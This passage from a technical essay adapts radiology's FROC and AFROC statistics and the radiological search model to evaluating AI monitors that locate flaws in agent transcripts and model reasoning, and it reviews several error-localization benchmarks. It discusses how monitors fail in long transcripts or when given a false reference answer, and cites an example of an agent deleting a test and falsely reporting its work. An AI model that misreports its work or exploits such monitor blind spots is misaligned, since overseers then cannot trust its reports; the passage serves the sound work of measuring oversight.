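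Some test sets have few or no clean documents, which leaves the false-alarm rate uncertain or undefined. A variant called AFROC1 replaces that rate with the share of all documents, flawed or clean, that have a stray mark rated t or higher. Thorén and colleagues used AFROC1 to compare how well radiologists detected abnormalities of any kind, because very few of their patients had no abnormalities. In the ten-document example, the AFROC1 area is 0.62 and the weighted version is 0.54. Tests on failed agent runs often include no clean runs, so they would have to use AFROC1. If failed runs get more stray marks than sound ones, as in the lung study, the monitor would score lower than it would on a normal mix of documents.

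### One area or one operating point

Developers of detection software often quote LLF at a fixed NLF, such as the share of lesions found with one false mark per image. Others average LLF over several NLF values. *Dataset and Benchmark for Enhancing Critical Retained Foreign Object Detection* (2025), which tests software that looks for objects left in patients after surgery, averages the share of objects found at preset false-positive rates per image.

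In a textbook, Chakraborty argues for using the whole wAFROC area instead. Its draft chapter *Chapter 27 FROC vs. wAFROC* simulates two readers examining 500 healthy and 700 diseased cases. One reader is worse at distinguishing lesions from healthy tissue but reports freely, while the other is better at it but reports only very suspicious regions.

| | Less skilled, lax | More skilled, strict |
|---|---|---|
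| NLF at the last point | 0.826 | 0.049 |
| LLF at the last point | 0.590 | 0.398 |
| wAFROC area | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Inferred ROC area | 0.750 | 0.745 |
| wAFROC area if both report every suspicion | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Inferred ROC area if both report every suspicion | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The strict reader's data end at an NLF of 0.049, so that reader has no LLF at an NLF of 0.5. Comparing the two readers at 0.049 would discard most of the lax reader's marks. The wAFROC area still ranks the readers correctly but understates the difference between them. The inferred ROC area is very slightly higher for the worse reader.

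The textbook also argues that the wAFROC area makes real differences easier to detect, because it showed larger gaps between simulated readers than the ROC area did. For two readers of nearly equal skill, for example, the gap was 0.061 for wAFROC and 0.037 for ROC. But wAFROC areas range from 0 to 1, while ROC areas better than guessing range only from 0.5 to 1. A wider scale increases the standard errors as well as the gaps, so larger gaps alone don't prove greater statistical power.

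The main objection to summarizing the curve with a single area is that an operator uses only a small part of the curve. With a base rate of 2%, a false-alarm rate of 1/3 would produce about 327 false alarms in every 1,000 documents. Few teams could review that many, yet 0.50 of the example monitor's area of 0.58 comes from false-alarm rates above 1/3.

Doerrich, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *TRUE-Colon*, compared polyp detectors for colonoscopy videos at a matched false-alarm rate, because the same rating threshold produces more false alarms in some detectors than in others. With the same threshold for both, RT-DETR found polyps in 72% of the frames that contained one, and YOLOv8 in 51%. But RT-DETR also raised false alarms on 8.2% of clean frames, compared with 2.0% for YOLOv8. When each had its own threshold, chosen to give a false-alarm rate of about 4%, the hit rates were 65% and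 61%. Most of RT-DETR's apparent advantage therefore came from flagging more frames. The detectors' AFROC curves differed most at low false-alarm rates, which matter most in a clinic, and the area under the whole curve would dilute this difference.

Doerrich and colleagues chose these thresholds using the test videos, but only to make the comparison fair. They warn against choosing a threshold for actual use this way.

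A partial area is a compromise that measures the area under the curve over only a limited range of false-alarm rates. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a brain-imaging study, calculates the AFROC area for false-alarm rates below 0.05 and divides it by 0.05 so the result runs from 0 to 1. *Validation of radiologists' findings by computer-aided detection (CAD) software in breast cancer*, a breast-screening study, uses false-alarm rates from 0 to 0.2 because screening requires few false alarms. Over the range from 0 to 0.2, the example monitor has a rescaled partial area of 0.25 for wAFROC, 0.40 for AFROC and 0.50 for the inferred ROC.

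Chakraborty objects that the limit is arbitrary and that some readers' FROC curves end before they reach it. The limit is much less arbitrary when an operator knows how many false alarms the reviewers can handle and sets it before the test. A curve that ends early also matters less then, because the operator can use the LLF at its last point. For a known deployment, LLF at the chosen false-alarm rate, or a partial area around it, is probably the more useful score. The whole wAFROC area is better for a public benchmark, because its users will choose different thresholds.

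### How uncertain an area is

Ten documents are far too few to measure an area well. The jackknife shows this by leaving out one document at a time and recalculating the score. Without F1, the example monitor's wAFROC area drops from 0.58 to 0.44. Without F3 or F4, it rises to 0.67. If Aᵢ is the area without document i, Ā is the mean of these areas and N is the number of documents,

standard error = √( (N − 1)/N · Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Ā)² ).

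This gives about 0.2, so a rough 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 1.0.

The bootstrap is an alternative that works for any of these scores, including LLF at a fixed false-alarm rate. To compare two monitors that have read the same documents, an evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Draw flawed documents at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, and do the same for clean documents.
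2. Keep all the marks that both monitors made on each drawn document.
3. Calculate both monitors' scores and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

The evaluator has to sample whole documents because marks in the same document are related. If an agent's transcript is confusing, a monitor may make several stray marks, and sampling marks separately would treat each one as independent evidence.

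Documents may be related too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* used three solutions to each of 79 physics questions, 237 in all. It draws questions and keeps all three solutions to each, because solutions to the same question share its difficulty. If the scores of solutions to the same question had a correlation of 0.5, treating all 237 as independent would make the intervals for an average score about 30% too narrow. For agent transcripts, the right unit to draw might be the task, or the code repository if several tasks share one.

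A test set can have many items but few independent units. The test videos in TRUE-Colon have 572,085 frames but only 21 polyps. The detectors differed in how early and how consistently they found each polyp, but Doerrich and colleagues report that these differences were within the variation between training runs and treat them as trends rather than a ranking.

### Comparing two monitors

Two monitors tested on the same documents can differ significantly even if their confidence intervals overlap, because a hard document tends to lower both scores and much of this shared variation cancels out in the difference. In a study by Thorén and colleagues, radiologists read scans of the same 49 patients at both doses. For detecting abnormalities of any kind, the AFROC1 area was 0.62 at the very low dose (95% interval 0.57 to 0.67) and 0.67 at the standard dose (0.60 to 0.74). The difference was statistically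 significant (p = 0.02) despite the wide overlap. If the two areas had come from separate patients and readers, intervals of this width would give a p-value of about 0.25.

The radiologists always read the low-dose scans first, so practice could explain some of the improvement, although the two readings were usually months apart. An evaluator can avoid this problem with AI monitors by giving each document a fresh context. This also prevents earlier work in the conversation from shifting the threshold, as earlier work did in Mazaheri and Mazaheri's experiment.

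The interval also depends on whether the monitors and documents are the only ones of interest or a sample from a larger group. Someone choosing between two particular monitors can treat the monitors as fixed and the documents as a sample, because the chosen monitor will read new documents. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* treats its eight monitors as fixed, so its intervals do not cover how a ninth monitor might perform.

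Imaging researchers often want their results to generalize to other readers as well. Thorén and colleagues treated both readers and patients as samples. *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use* did the same, using the wAFROC area to measure how software affected the reading of chest X-rays. The standard methods compare the average difference in score with how much that difference varies between readers and between cases. They work with any score that reduces a reader's marks to one number, including all the areas above.

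The equivalent question for AI monitors might be whether a new prompt helps monitors in general. To answer it, an evaluator would have to test several monitors with the old and new prompts and include the variation between monitors in the interval. A handful of models from a few developers is hardly a random sample, so it may be more honest to treat the models as fixed and report the difference between prompts for each one.

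Treating the documents as fixed is harder to justify. *Generating synthetic contrast enhancement from non-contrast chest computed tomography* treated its cases as fixed because it had few of them. This removes the uncertainty from having few cases, but the result applies only to those cases. Similarly, a monitor that beats another on 30 transcripts may not beat it on another 30.

### Intervals from a fitted model

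*A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices*, from December 2025, takes a different approach. It fits a model of how marks arise, which gives a smooth curve as well as intervals for the AFROC area and for LLF at a chosen false-alarm rate. The model has four parts:

- The reader marks each true span with probability p.
- The number of stray marks on a clean document has a Poisson distribution with mean λ. This is the usual distribution for counts of independent events.
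- The ratings of correct marks have a distribution G.
- The ratings of stray marks on clean documents have a distribution F.

G(t) and F(t) are the shares of those ratings that lie below t. An average of λ(1 − F(t)) stray marks per clean document are then rated above t, and the chance that a document has none is e^(−λ(1 − F(t))). This leads directly to the AFROC area. A marked span with rating Y outranks a clean document if the document has no stray mark above Y, and a missed span scores half a point if the document has no marks at all. So

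AFROC area = p · E[e^(−λ(1 − F(Y)))] + (1 − p) · e^(−λ)/2,

where E is the average over the ratings of correct marks.

To find LLF at a false-alarm rate of q, one solves 1 − e^(−λ(1 − F(t))) = q for the threshold t, which gives F(t) = 1 + ln(1 − q)/λ. LLF is then p(1 − G(t)). For example, a monitor might mark 80% of true spans and make an average of 0.5 stray marks per clean document, with normally distributed ratings that have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 2 for correct marks and 1 for stray marks. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, F(t) is 0.79, so t is 1.80. About 58% of correct marks have ratings above t, so LLF is 0.46.

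The researchers tested the method on 10,000 simulated data sets for each of several settings. Its 95% intervals for the AFROC area contained the true value 94.0% to 95.1% of the time. Bootstrap intervals had equally good coverage and were only about 3 to 7% wider. The margin of error for both methods was about ±0.04 with 200 flawed and 200 clean cases, and about ±0.08 with 50 of each. An evaluator who wants to measure a monitor's AFROC area to within a few hundredths therefore needs hundreds of documents.

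On real data, the two methods gave almost the same results. For the lung software, tested on 344 patients with a total of 201 lesions, the fitted model gave an area of 0.896 (0.865 to 0.926), and the observed curve with a bootstrap gave 0.900 (0.869 to 0.930).

The fitted model is riskier to use with AI monitors, because it assumes that marks in the same document are independent once the rating distributions are known. The paper argues that this is plausible for software that scores each location separately. But a language model usually lists all its marks in one answer, and each mark can influence the next. The simulations included only weak dependence between ratings in the same case, with a correlation of about 0.08, yet this still reduced the coverage of the intervals for LLF at a 10% false-alarm rate to about 92% in most settings.

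The method also assumes continuous ratings, but language models tend to give the same few round numbers. A bootstrap over whole documents makes neither assumption and loses little precision, so it is the safer default for monitors.

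## Modelling search, discriminability and threshold together

The areas in the last section can rank monitors, but they don't show why a monitor misses a true span. The monitor may never have picked out the passage as a candidate, or it may have rated it too low to report. Chakraborty introduced the radiological search model in 2006, and it separates these two causes. The current version is in *The radiological search model (RSM)*, a chapter of his online textbook.

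### Noticing and judging

The model builds on Nodine and Kundel's account of how radiologists read an image. The radiologist first glances at the image, mostly using peripheral vision, to pick out suspicious regions, then looks straight at each one and decides whether to report it. *The FROC paradigm and visual search* compares the first glance to the low-magnification spotter scope on a telescope, which is used to find the part of the sky worth magnifying.

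A suspicious region is a candidate, and it becomes a mark only if its rating reaches the threshold. In the first section's example, the monitor never marked message 38, where the agent falsely reported that it had converted the tests. Perhaps the monitor never connected this report with the deleted test, so message 38 was not a candidate. Or perhaps it considered the report and rated it below the threshold. The output would be the same in both cases.

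A language model processes every word, so "noticing" a passage here means treating it, at some point, as a possible problem. Some tools do this in a separate stage before they choose an answer. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that looks for the decisive error in a failed agent run. It first examines every step and lists possible errors. It then traces where each one came from and what it affected, which can add steps to the list. Finally, it picks the decisive error from the list, so it can't pick a step that was never listed.

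### The four parameters

- **λ** (lambda) is the mean number of false candidates per document.
- **ν** (nu) is the chance that the monitor notices a given true span.
- **μ** (mu) is the distance between the mean ratings of true and false candidates, in standard deviations.
- **ζ** (zeta) is the threshold.

Here λ includes false candidates that the monitor rates too low to report, whereas λ in the previous section's fitted model counted only reported stray marks.

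The number of false candidates in a document has a Poisson distribution. Ratings are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for false candidates and μ for true ones. The share of false candidates rated above ζ is therefore Φ(−ζ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x. Multiplying by the mean number of false candidates gives

NLF = λΦ(−ζ).

A true span gets a correct mark only if the monitor notices it, which has probability ν, and then rates it above ζ, which has probability Φ(μ − ζ). So

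LLF = νΦ(μ − ζ).

As the threshold falls, both Φ terms approach 1 and the FROC curve approaches its end at (λ, ν). Lowering the threshold further has no effect because the monitor has no candidates left to report. The parameter μ resembles d', but it compares true spans with passages the monitor wrongly found suspicious, instead of comparing flawed documents with clean ones.

The false-alarm rate on clean documents is 1 − e^(−NLF), as in the previous section's fitted model. *ROC predictions of the RSM* writes this as 1 − e^(−λΦ(−ζ)). Even at the lowest threshold, a fraction e^(−λ) of clean documents get no marks because they have no candidates.

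The notation varies between versions of the textbook. An older chapter, *The radiological search model*, writes λ′ and ν′ for the two quantities above and uses plain λ and ν for "intrinsic" versions that don't depend on μ. The current chapter uses λ and ν as here and writes the intrinsic versions as λᵢ and νᵢ, with

λ = λᵢ/μ and ν = 1 − e^(−μνᵢ).

The reasoning is that a conspicuous lesion is easier to find and leaves less reason to suspect anything else. For example, when μ is 2, intrinsic values of 1 and 0.46 correspond to a λ of 0.5 and a ν of 0.6. Using the intrinsic values directly in the formulas for NLF and LLF would give the wrong curve. The link between μ and ν may be weaker for AI monitors, since a model could judge a passage well when someone points to it but still overlook it in a long transcript.

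### Two monitors with different weaknesses

Suppose monitor A has a λ of 1, a ν of 0.9 and a μ of 1, while monitor B has a λ of 0.5, a ν of 0.6 and a μ of 2. (These are not the A and B of the first section.) A notices more of the true spans but is worse at telling them from false candidates.

If reviewers can handle 0.25 stray marks per document, A can report a quarter of its false candidates. Its threshold is then 0.67, and its LLF is 0.9 × Φ(0.33), or 56%. B can report half of its false candidates, so its threshold is 0 and its LLF is 0.6 × Φ(2), or 59%.

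| Stray marks per document (NLF) | True spans A finds | True spans B finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 23% | 46% |
| 0.10 | 35% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 56% | 59% |
| 0.50 | 76% | 60% (limit) |
| 1.00 | 90% (limit) | Not reachable |

B is much better when reviewers can tolerate only a few stray marks. The curves cross at an NLF of about 0.27, and beyond that A is better. A can approach 90% with a low enough threshold, while B can never pass 60%.

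At an NLF of 0.25, the two monitors miss similar numbers of true spans, but for different reasons. A never notices 10% of the true spans and rates another 34% too low, so it misses 44%. B never notices 40% and rates another 1% too low, so it misses 41%.

Whole-document scores would hardly distinguish the two monitors. Both raise false alarms on 22% of clean documents. If each flawed document has one true span, their hit rates are 66% and 68%, and d' is about 1.2 for both.

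### What each parameter suggests repairing

The next table starts from the same operating point and changes one parameter at a time, with the threshold fixed. NLF stays at 0.25 because it depends on neither ν nor μ.

| Change | True spans A finds | True spans B finds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 59% |
| ν rises by 0.1 | 63% | 68% |
| μ rises by 1 | 82% | 60% |

Better judgement would help B very little, because B already rates nearly every true span it notices above the threshold. It needs a higher ν, and the obvious first step is to change what it reads. For example, Deng and colleagues split a long run into segments and give the model one segment in full with summaries of the others. The survey *Agent System Operations* (2026) describes systems in which a cheaper model selects suspicious regions and a language model examines only those.

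Such a filter also limits how many errors the second model can find, because any error the filter removes is lost. *TRAJDEBUG* names this as a limitation of its own staged tool, which normally summarizes distant parts of a run. When the researchers cut off the excess text instead, the tool's accuracy in finding the critical step of customer-service runs fell from 53% to 20%. A single prompt to the same model, with its input cut off the same way, reached 43%. Adding stages to a monitor can therefore make it less accurate if the first stage receives too little of the run.

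A's main weakness is its low μ, so it needs a better way to judge the passages it has already noticed. A stronger model, a reference answer, or the earlier tool result that a claim depends on might help. Deng and colleagues found that removing information about how errors spread between steps lowered accuracy even when the list of candidates stayed the same, so this information must have improved the final judgement, though it may also have helped the search.

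A monitor with a high λ needs better knowledge of what ordinary work looks like. If monitor A had half as many false candidates, it could lower its threshold to 0 and find 76% of true spans with no more stray marks than before. Changing the threshold alone makes sense when ν and μ are both high and the monitor still reports too little or too much.

In *Search and classification performances*, Chakraborty suggests that radiologists who search poorly train on many healthy cases, to learn which normal variations resemble lesions. This should reduce λ, but B's problem is its low ν. His score for search performance multiplies the chance of finding a lesion by the chance of having no false candidates. For documents with one true span, it equals νe^(−λ), which is 0.33 for A and 0.36 for B, although A notices 50% more true spans than B. An evaluator deciding what to repair should therefore look at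 λ and ν separately.

### Estimating the parameters

A monitor's marks don't show the candidates it left unreported, so an evaluator has to estimate λ and ν. One operating point gives two measurements, NLF and LLF, for four unknowns. Each further rating level adds two measurements and one new threshold, so an evaluator needs at least three levels to estimate all the unknowns and a fourth to check the fit. Even then, if the monitor reports only its highest-rated candidates, the estimate of ν depends heavily on the assumed shape of the rating distribution.

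Researchers can measure λ and ν more directly in radiologists by tracking their eye movements to see which regions they examined. For a monitor with separate stages, they can use the list of candidates for the same purpose.

Chakraborty also proposes a direct test for μ. The radiologist sees two images, one with a pointer to a lesion and the other with a pointer to a false candidate, and picks the lesion. If the share of correct choices is PC, then

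μ = √2 · z(PC).

A would choose correctly 76% of the time and B 92%. The false candidates must come from the same reader's earlier search, since a randomly chosen healthy region is easier to reject and would inflate the estimate of μ. Chakraborty found the study hard to run because radiologists remember lesions they have already seen. An AI monitor largely avoids this problem because it can judge each pair in a fresh context.

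### How well the assumptions fit text

The model treats candidates in the same document as independent. Chakraborty acknowledges in *The FROC should not be used to measure performance* that this is not quite true of radiologists, who seem to report more cautiously when an image looks diseased.

Agent transcripts probably depart further from independence, because one mistake often causes others, and a monitor that detects one error in a chain is likely to detect the next. For *TRAJDEBUG*, annotators found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, an average of 7.6 per run. Each run had only one critical error, and the agents later repaired 62% of the others. A monitor looking for the critical error could flag any of the others by mistake.

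Clustered candidates lower the false-alarm rate predicted from a given NLF. An NLF of 0.25 implies false alarms on 22% of clean documents if stray marks are independent, but on only 12% if they always come in pairs. An evaluator can test the Poisson assumption by comparing the rate it predicts with the observed rate. Rough figures for breast screening in *The FROC paradigm and visual search* suggest mild clustering. Radiologists marked about 10% of cases, and about 10% of the marked cases had two marks. Under a Poisson distribution, only about 5% of the marked cases would have two or more.

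The assumption that ratings are normally distributed is a smaller problem than it seems. Language models tend to give a few round numbers, but the search model uses only the order of the ratings and fits a separate threshold for each level. The assumption that true and false candidates have equal spreads is more doubtful, as it is for whole documents. If true candidates vary more than false ones, the estimate of μ will depend on which thresholds the evaluator used.

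A fixed λ also works only if documents are of similar length. A transcript three times as long might contain three times as many suspicious-looking passages. A's λ would then be 3, and at its old threshold it would make 0.75 stray marks per document and raise false alarms on 53% of clean documents. To return to 0.25 stray marks, A would have to raise its threshold to 1.38, and its LLF would fall from 56% to 32%. B's would fall from 59% to 51%. Both would fall even though the monitors notice and judge true spans as well as before. An evaluator should therefore estimate λ separately for short and long documents, or express it per 10,000 tokens.

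### Whether noticing fails in long transcripts

Monitors find fewer errors in long transcripts. In *TRAJDEBUG*, the accuracy of existing methods at finding the critical step fell from 35–50% on short runs to below 15% on long ones. But the longer runs also contained more non-critical errors that could mislead the monitors, so the drop doesn't show that they had stopped detecting errors. Long runs may also come from harder tasks.

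Adding harmless text to a transcript avoids some of these problems, because the flaw stays the same. *Classifier Context Rot*, by Martin and Roger, found that Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first. A miss rate can rise thirtyfold only if it starts at about 3% or less, so the ratio alone doesn't show how many actions a monitor missed in the end. The monitors returned only a yes or no for the whole transcript, and Martin and Roger did not measure false alarms precisely, so some of the increase could come from a stricter threshold.

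Two other results look like evidence about noticing but have simpler explanations:

- *AgentProcessBench* (2026) examined the longest quarter of runs in each of its data sets. Accuracy in finding the first error fell more than accuracy in labelling individual steps. But finding the first error also requires passing every sound step before it, and a longer run gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm first.
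- *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found no clear relation between length and accuracy when a small model, Qwen-7B, looked for errors in automatically generated runs. Only 31 of those runs were longer than 2,000 tokens, which is very short for an agent transcript. In a set of hand-built systems, the exact step was particularly hard to find in very long logs.

Somewhat better evidence comes from models that can't skip a passage. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) compared process reward models, which score each part of a reasoning trace, with critics, which read the whole trace and then criticise it. The critics' F1 fell markedly as traces reached 4,000 to 7,000 tokens. The process reward models scored lower overall, but length affected them less, as one would expect if the critics were overlooking passages. These were older models, and F1 also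 depends on the threshold.

Length can also harm judgement. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Their performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when they could perfectly retrieve the relevant information. It fell by a similar amount when the evidence was placed immediately before the question. A monitor might therefore find a suspicious message in a long transcript but still judge it badly, which would mean a lower μ. Having the model recite the relevant evidence before answering reduced the problem. A monitor could similarly quote the instruction and the tool result that bear on each candidate before rating it.

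A further experiment could separate the two causes. The evaluator would collect the true spans that a monitor missed in long transcripts, point to each one without shortening the transcript, and ask the monitor to rate it. If the monitor now rated a span above its threshold, it had probably overlooked that span the first time. If the rating stayed low, the problem would lie in the monitor's judgement. The evaluator would also have to point to sound passages, because pointing to any passage may raise its rating.

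## What tests of AI error localization have found

Most tests of AI monitors measure either detection or localization. AutoMonitor-Bench, for example, doesn't test localization, and many localization tests contain no clean documents. *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of physics solutions by Yeadon and colleagues, measures both on the same documents.

### Errors in physics solutions

The 79 questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions that current models often get wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions. The researchers didn't insert any errors.

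Each solution has two independent labels. One records whether the final answer is correct, and the other identifies the first step that contains a false claim. Trying an approach and dropping it doesn't count as an error, but a false claim made along the way does. By these labels, 130 solutions had no errors, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the correct answer despite a false claim.

Eight monitors read the solutions without seeing the correct answers. Each returned a verdict, the number of the first false step, and a confidence from 0 to 100 that the solution contained an error. The hit rates, false-alarm rates and AUCs in the table come from the study, and d' and c were calculated from the published rates.

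| Monitor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | AUC | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 73% | 4% | 0.90 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 18% | 0.82 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 39% | 10% | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 16% | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 46% | 0.57 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 92% | 0.47 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 34% | 26% | 0.54 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
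| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 62% | 0.51 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

Fable 5 and Grok 4.3 have almost the same threshold, so the gap between their hit rates comes from discriminability. DeepSeek has the highest hit rate, but only because it flags nearly everything. Its d' is about the same as Llama's, and it has so few misses that the estimate is imprecise, with a rough 95% interval from −0.1 to 1.1. Because that interval includes zero, DeepSeek may not be able to tell flawed solutions from clean ones at all.

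The confidence ratings were of little use for the weaker monitors. A yes/no verdict alone gives an AUC equal to its balanced accuracy, so a useful rating should give a higher AUC. Fable 5's ratings did, with an AUC of 0.90 against a balanced accuracy of 0.84. For the four monitors with the lowest balanced accuracy, the ratings did slightly worse than the verdicts alone. DeepSeek's AUC, for example, was 0.47, while its balanced accuracy was 0.53. Some monitors may have rated their confidence in the verdict instead of the probability of an error, which would give a confident "no error" a high rating.

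### Where the marks landed

In another condition, the monitors also saw the reference answer. The prompt described this answer as known to be correct and included a warning that a correct answer doesn't prove that the reasoning is sound. Mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796. Exact localization, the share of flawed solutions in which the monitor named the right step, rose from 0.261 to 0.379.

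The next table shows what happened on the 107 flawed solutions, pooled over all monitors.

| Position of the mark | No answer | Certified answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first false step | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| On the first false step | 26.1% | 37.8% |
| After the first false step | 20.9% | 34.7% |
| No mark | 38.3% | 16.5% |

Giving monitors the certified answer mostly made them mark more of the flawed solutions and did little to improve where they put the marks. The share of marks on flawed solutions that were on the right step rose from 42% to 45%, while the share that fell after that step rose from 34% to 42%. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that monitors may work backwards from the wrong conclusion, though their experiment can't confirm this.

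After correction for lucky matches, the skill score under the exact rule rose from about 0.20 without the answer to 0.31 with it. When a mark within one step of the label also counted, the score with the answer was 0.32. Much of this gain came from the monitors flagging more often. Among the flawed solutions they marked, the published figures imply that skill under the exact rule rose only from about 0.34 to 0.37.

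The study's figures also allow a rough AFROC score. When a monitor has a single threshold, the area under its AFROC curve is

AFROC area = (1 + LLF − false-alarm rate)/2.

This is balanced accuracy with LLF in place of the hit rate. Each flawed solution here has one true span, so LLF is the same as exact localization. When monitors did not have the certified answer, their mean false-alarm rate was 0.345, which gives an average area of 0.46. When they had it, the rate was 0.243, which gives an area of 0.57. A monitor that marked nothing would score 0.50, which is better than the average monitor did without the answer. DeepSeek's false alarms pull the average down, and the better monitors must have scored well above it. The labels are also strict, because a mark on a real error counts as wrong if an earlier step was already false.

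The monitors named the right step most often, with an exact localization rate of 0.418, when they gave a verdict, then saw the certified answer and could revise. But their false-alarm rate was also higher, at 0.295, so the AFROC area was 0.56, about the same as when they saw the answer from the start.

### How far the annotators agreed

Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 labelled all 237 in a five-round debate. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

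On solutions that both sides had labelled, they agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 95.6% of cases and on whether there was an error in 79.3%. When both named a false step, they picked the same one only 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choice. The 43% figure mentioned earlier for agreement on the exact step comes from a pilot in which six people labelled 18 solutions. Their labels were within one step of each other in 64% of comparisons.

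A monitor that marks a flawed solution and names the labelled step 42% of the time matches the label almost as often as the physicists and the two models agreed with each other. On the 19 flawed solutions where both sides and the final label named the same step, exact localization was 0.382 without the answer and 0.632 with it. These were probably the clearest errors, so the true scores for the whole set may be lower even with perfect labels.

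If the annotators missed a subtle error and labeled a solution clean, a monitor that correctly flags the error is counted as raising a false alarm. Such misses are most likely when the final answer was correct, because the annotators knew the reference answer while labeling.

### What the certified answer really tests

A program that only compared each final answer with the reference would catch all 83 solutions with a wrong answer, miss all 24 with a correct answer but a flawed argument, and raise no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.888, which is higher than the monitors' average when they were given the certified answer, even though the program couldn't locate any errors.

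The monitors' gains followed the same pattern. When they had the certified answer, their mean hit rate rose by 30 percentage points on solutions with a wrong answer. On the 24 solutions with a correct answer, it fell by 8 points, although the 95% interval runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3.

Signal detection theory helps explain that fall. Among solutions with a correct answer, the mean hit rate fell from about 52% to 44% and the mean false-alarm rate from about 34% to 24% when the monitors were given the answer. Treating these averages as one monitor's rates gives a d' of 0.45 without the answer and 0.54 with it, while c rises from 0.17 to 0.43. Seeing that the answer matched apparently made the monitors more reluctant to flag, but hardly changed how well they could check the argument.

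The 24 solutions are the most relevant to safety, because an AI system that cheats can also produce an acceptable result by unacceptable means. But few of them closely resemble cheating. Only two had a serious flaw in the argument for the answer. In eight, the false claim was part of a side exploration or the model later corrected it. In seven, the claim concerned something the question hadn't asked, and in another seven, the answer would have been the same without it. The lead author also had to settle 16 of the 24 labels.

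In a further experiment, Yeadon and colleagues left 82 flawed solutions unchanged but told seven monitors that each solution's wrong conclusion was the known correct answer. The share of solutions flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the monitors saw the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they saw no answer. Good monitors were just as vulnerable, with Fable 5's rate falling from 83% with no answer to 19% with the false one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 84% to 27%.

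Seeing the false answer led monitors to miss even errors they could find without it. In 177 cases, a monitor identified the exact false step when shown no answer. It passed the solution in 98 of those cases when shown the false answer, compared with two when shown the true answer.

The reverse swap used 50 clean solutions and certified as correct another model's wrong answer to the same question. Flagging rose by 58 points. In 83% of newly flagged solutions, the monitor identified a step in the middle of the argument as the error, although every step was labeled sound. A monitor that flags a specific step has therefore not necessarily found a problem there.

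Wrong reference answers also occur outside laboratory experiments. Of the 99 questions the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically defective. A test of how well a monitor checks reasoning should include at least one condition in which the monitor doesn't see the reference answer.

### Unsupported claims

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines 6,461 AI-written answers, summaries, biographies and translations from six collections in which people labelled the passages that the evidence doesn't support. The main score compares a model's marks with the labelled passages word by word. A separate analysis counts a labelled passage as found if any of the model's marks overlaps it. By this rule, GPT-5-mini found 7,542 of 10,066 labelled passages (75%).

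Huang and Lane take this as a sign that many apparent errors are only disagreements about boundaries. The "any overlap" rule overstates how many are. Marks that were longer than the true span exceeded it by 23 words on average, and each text contains only about ten unsupported words. Some of these long marks probably overlapped a true span by chance.

Among the 2,524 true spans that GPT-5-mini missed entirely, GPT-5.4 judged 64% to be labelling errors. Leaving those out would raise the share of true spans that GPT-5-mini found from 75% to about 89%. This correction can only raise the share, because nobody checked the labels on the spans that GPT-5-mini did find. Both models also come from OpenAI and may overlook the same things.

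The benchmark doesn't count stray marks. GPT-5-mini's word-level precision ranged from 0.26 to 0.61 across the nine test sets, and its recall from 0.36 to 0.94. These scores are averages over texts, including clean ones, where F1 is 1 if the monitor marks nothing and 0 otherwise. The average F1 on clean texts is therefore the share that the monitor left unmarked. Qwen3-4B's average was 0.13 without written reasoning and 0.67 with it, so reasoning apparently cut its false-alarm rate from 87% to 33%.

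Olmo-3-7B-Think, with an automatically optimized prompt, scored highest of the prompted models on one question-and-answer dataset. Its precision, recall, F1 and sentence-level F1 were all 0.79. On a dataset of descriptions written from data, all four were 0.36. The four numbers most likely match because the model marked almost nothing and got its score from texts that had no errors.

The monitors in this test include two classifiers that score every word, but Huang and Lane didn't vary a threshold. They chose F1 partly because several other systems return passages without comparable scores.

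*Enoki* (2026) points out that annotators often mark a whole phrase when only a small part of it is wrong. These wide labels may also lower the recall of monitors that flag only the wrong part.

### Translation errors

Monitors that look for translation errors tend to mark too much. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3 models on Chinese–English and English–German translations from WMT's 2023 benchmark, comparing the models' marks with the labels word by word. On Chinese–English, their best system marked nearly 70% of the erroneous words, but its F1 was only 0.34. These figures imply a precision of about 22%, or roughly seven wrongly marked words for every two correct ones.

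On the translation set in SHAM-Bench, GPT-5-mini showed the same imbalance to a lesser degree, with a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.38. Some of the extra flags may be legitimate, since a sentence has many acceptable translations, and Perrella and colleagues found that even professional annotators often disagree about which words are wrong.

Xu and colleagues varied how many types of error the prompt described. Longer lists led the model to find more errors and raise more false alarms, as a lower threshold would. Their system therefore starts with a short list and lengthens it only for translations that seem to need it. But a longer list also gives the model new kinds of error to look for, so it could also change discriminability. Rating each mark and varying the cutoff would separate the two effects.

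### Failures in agent runs

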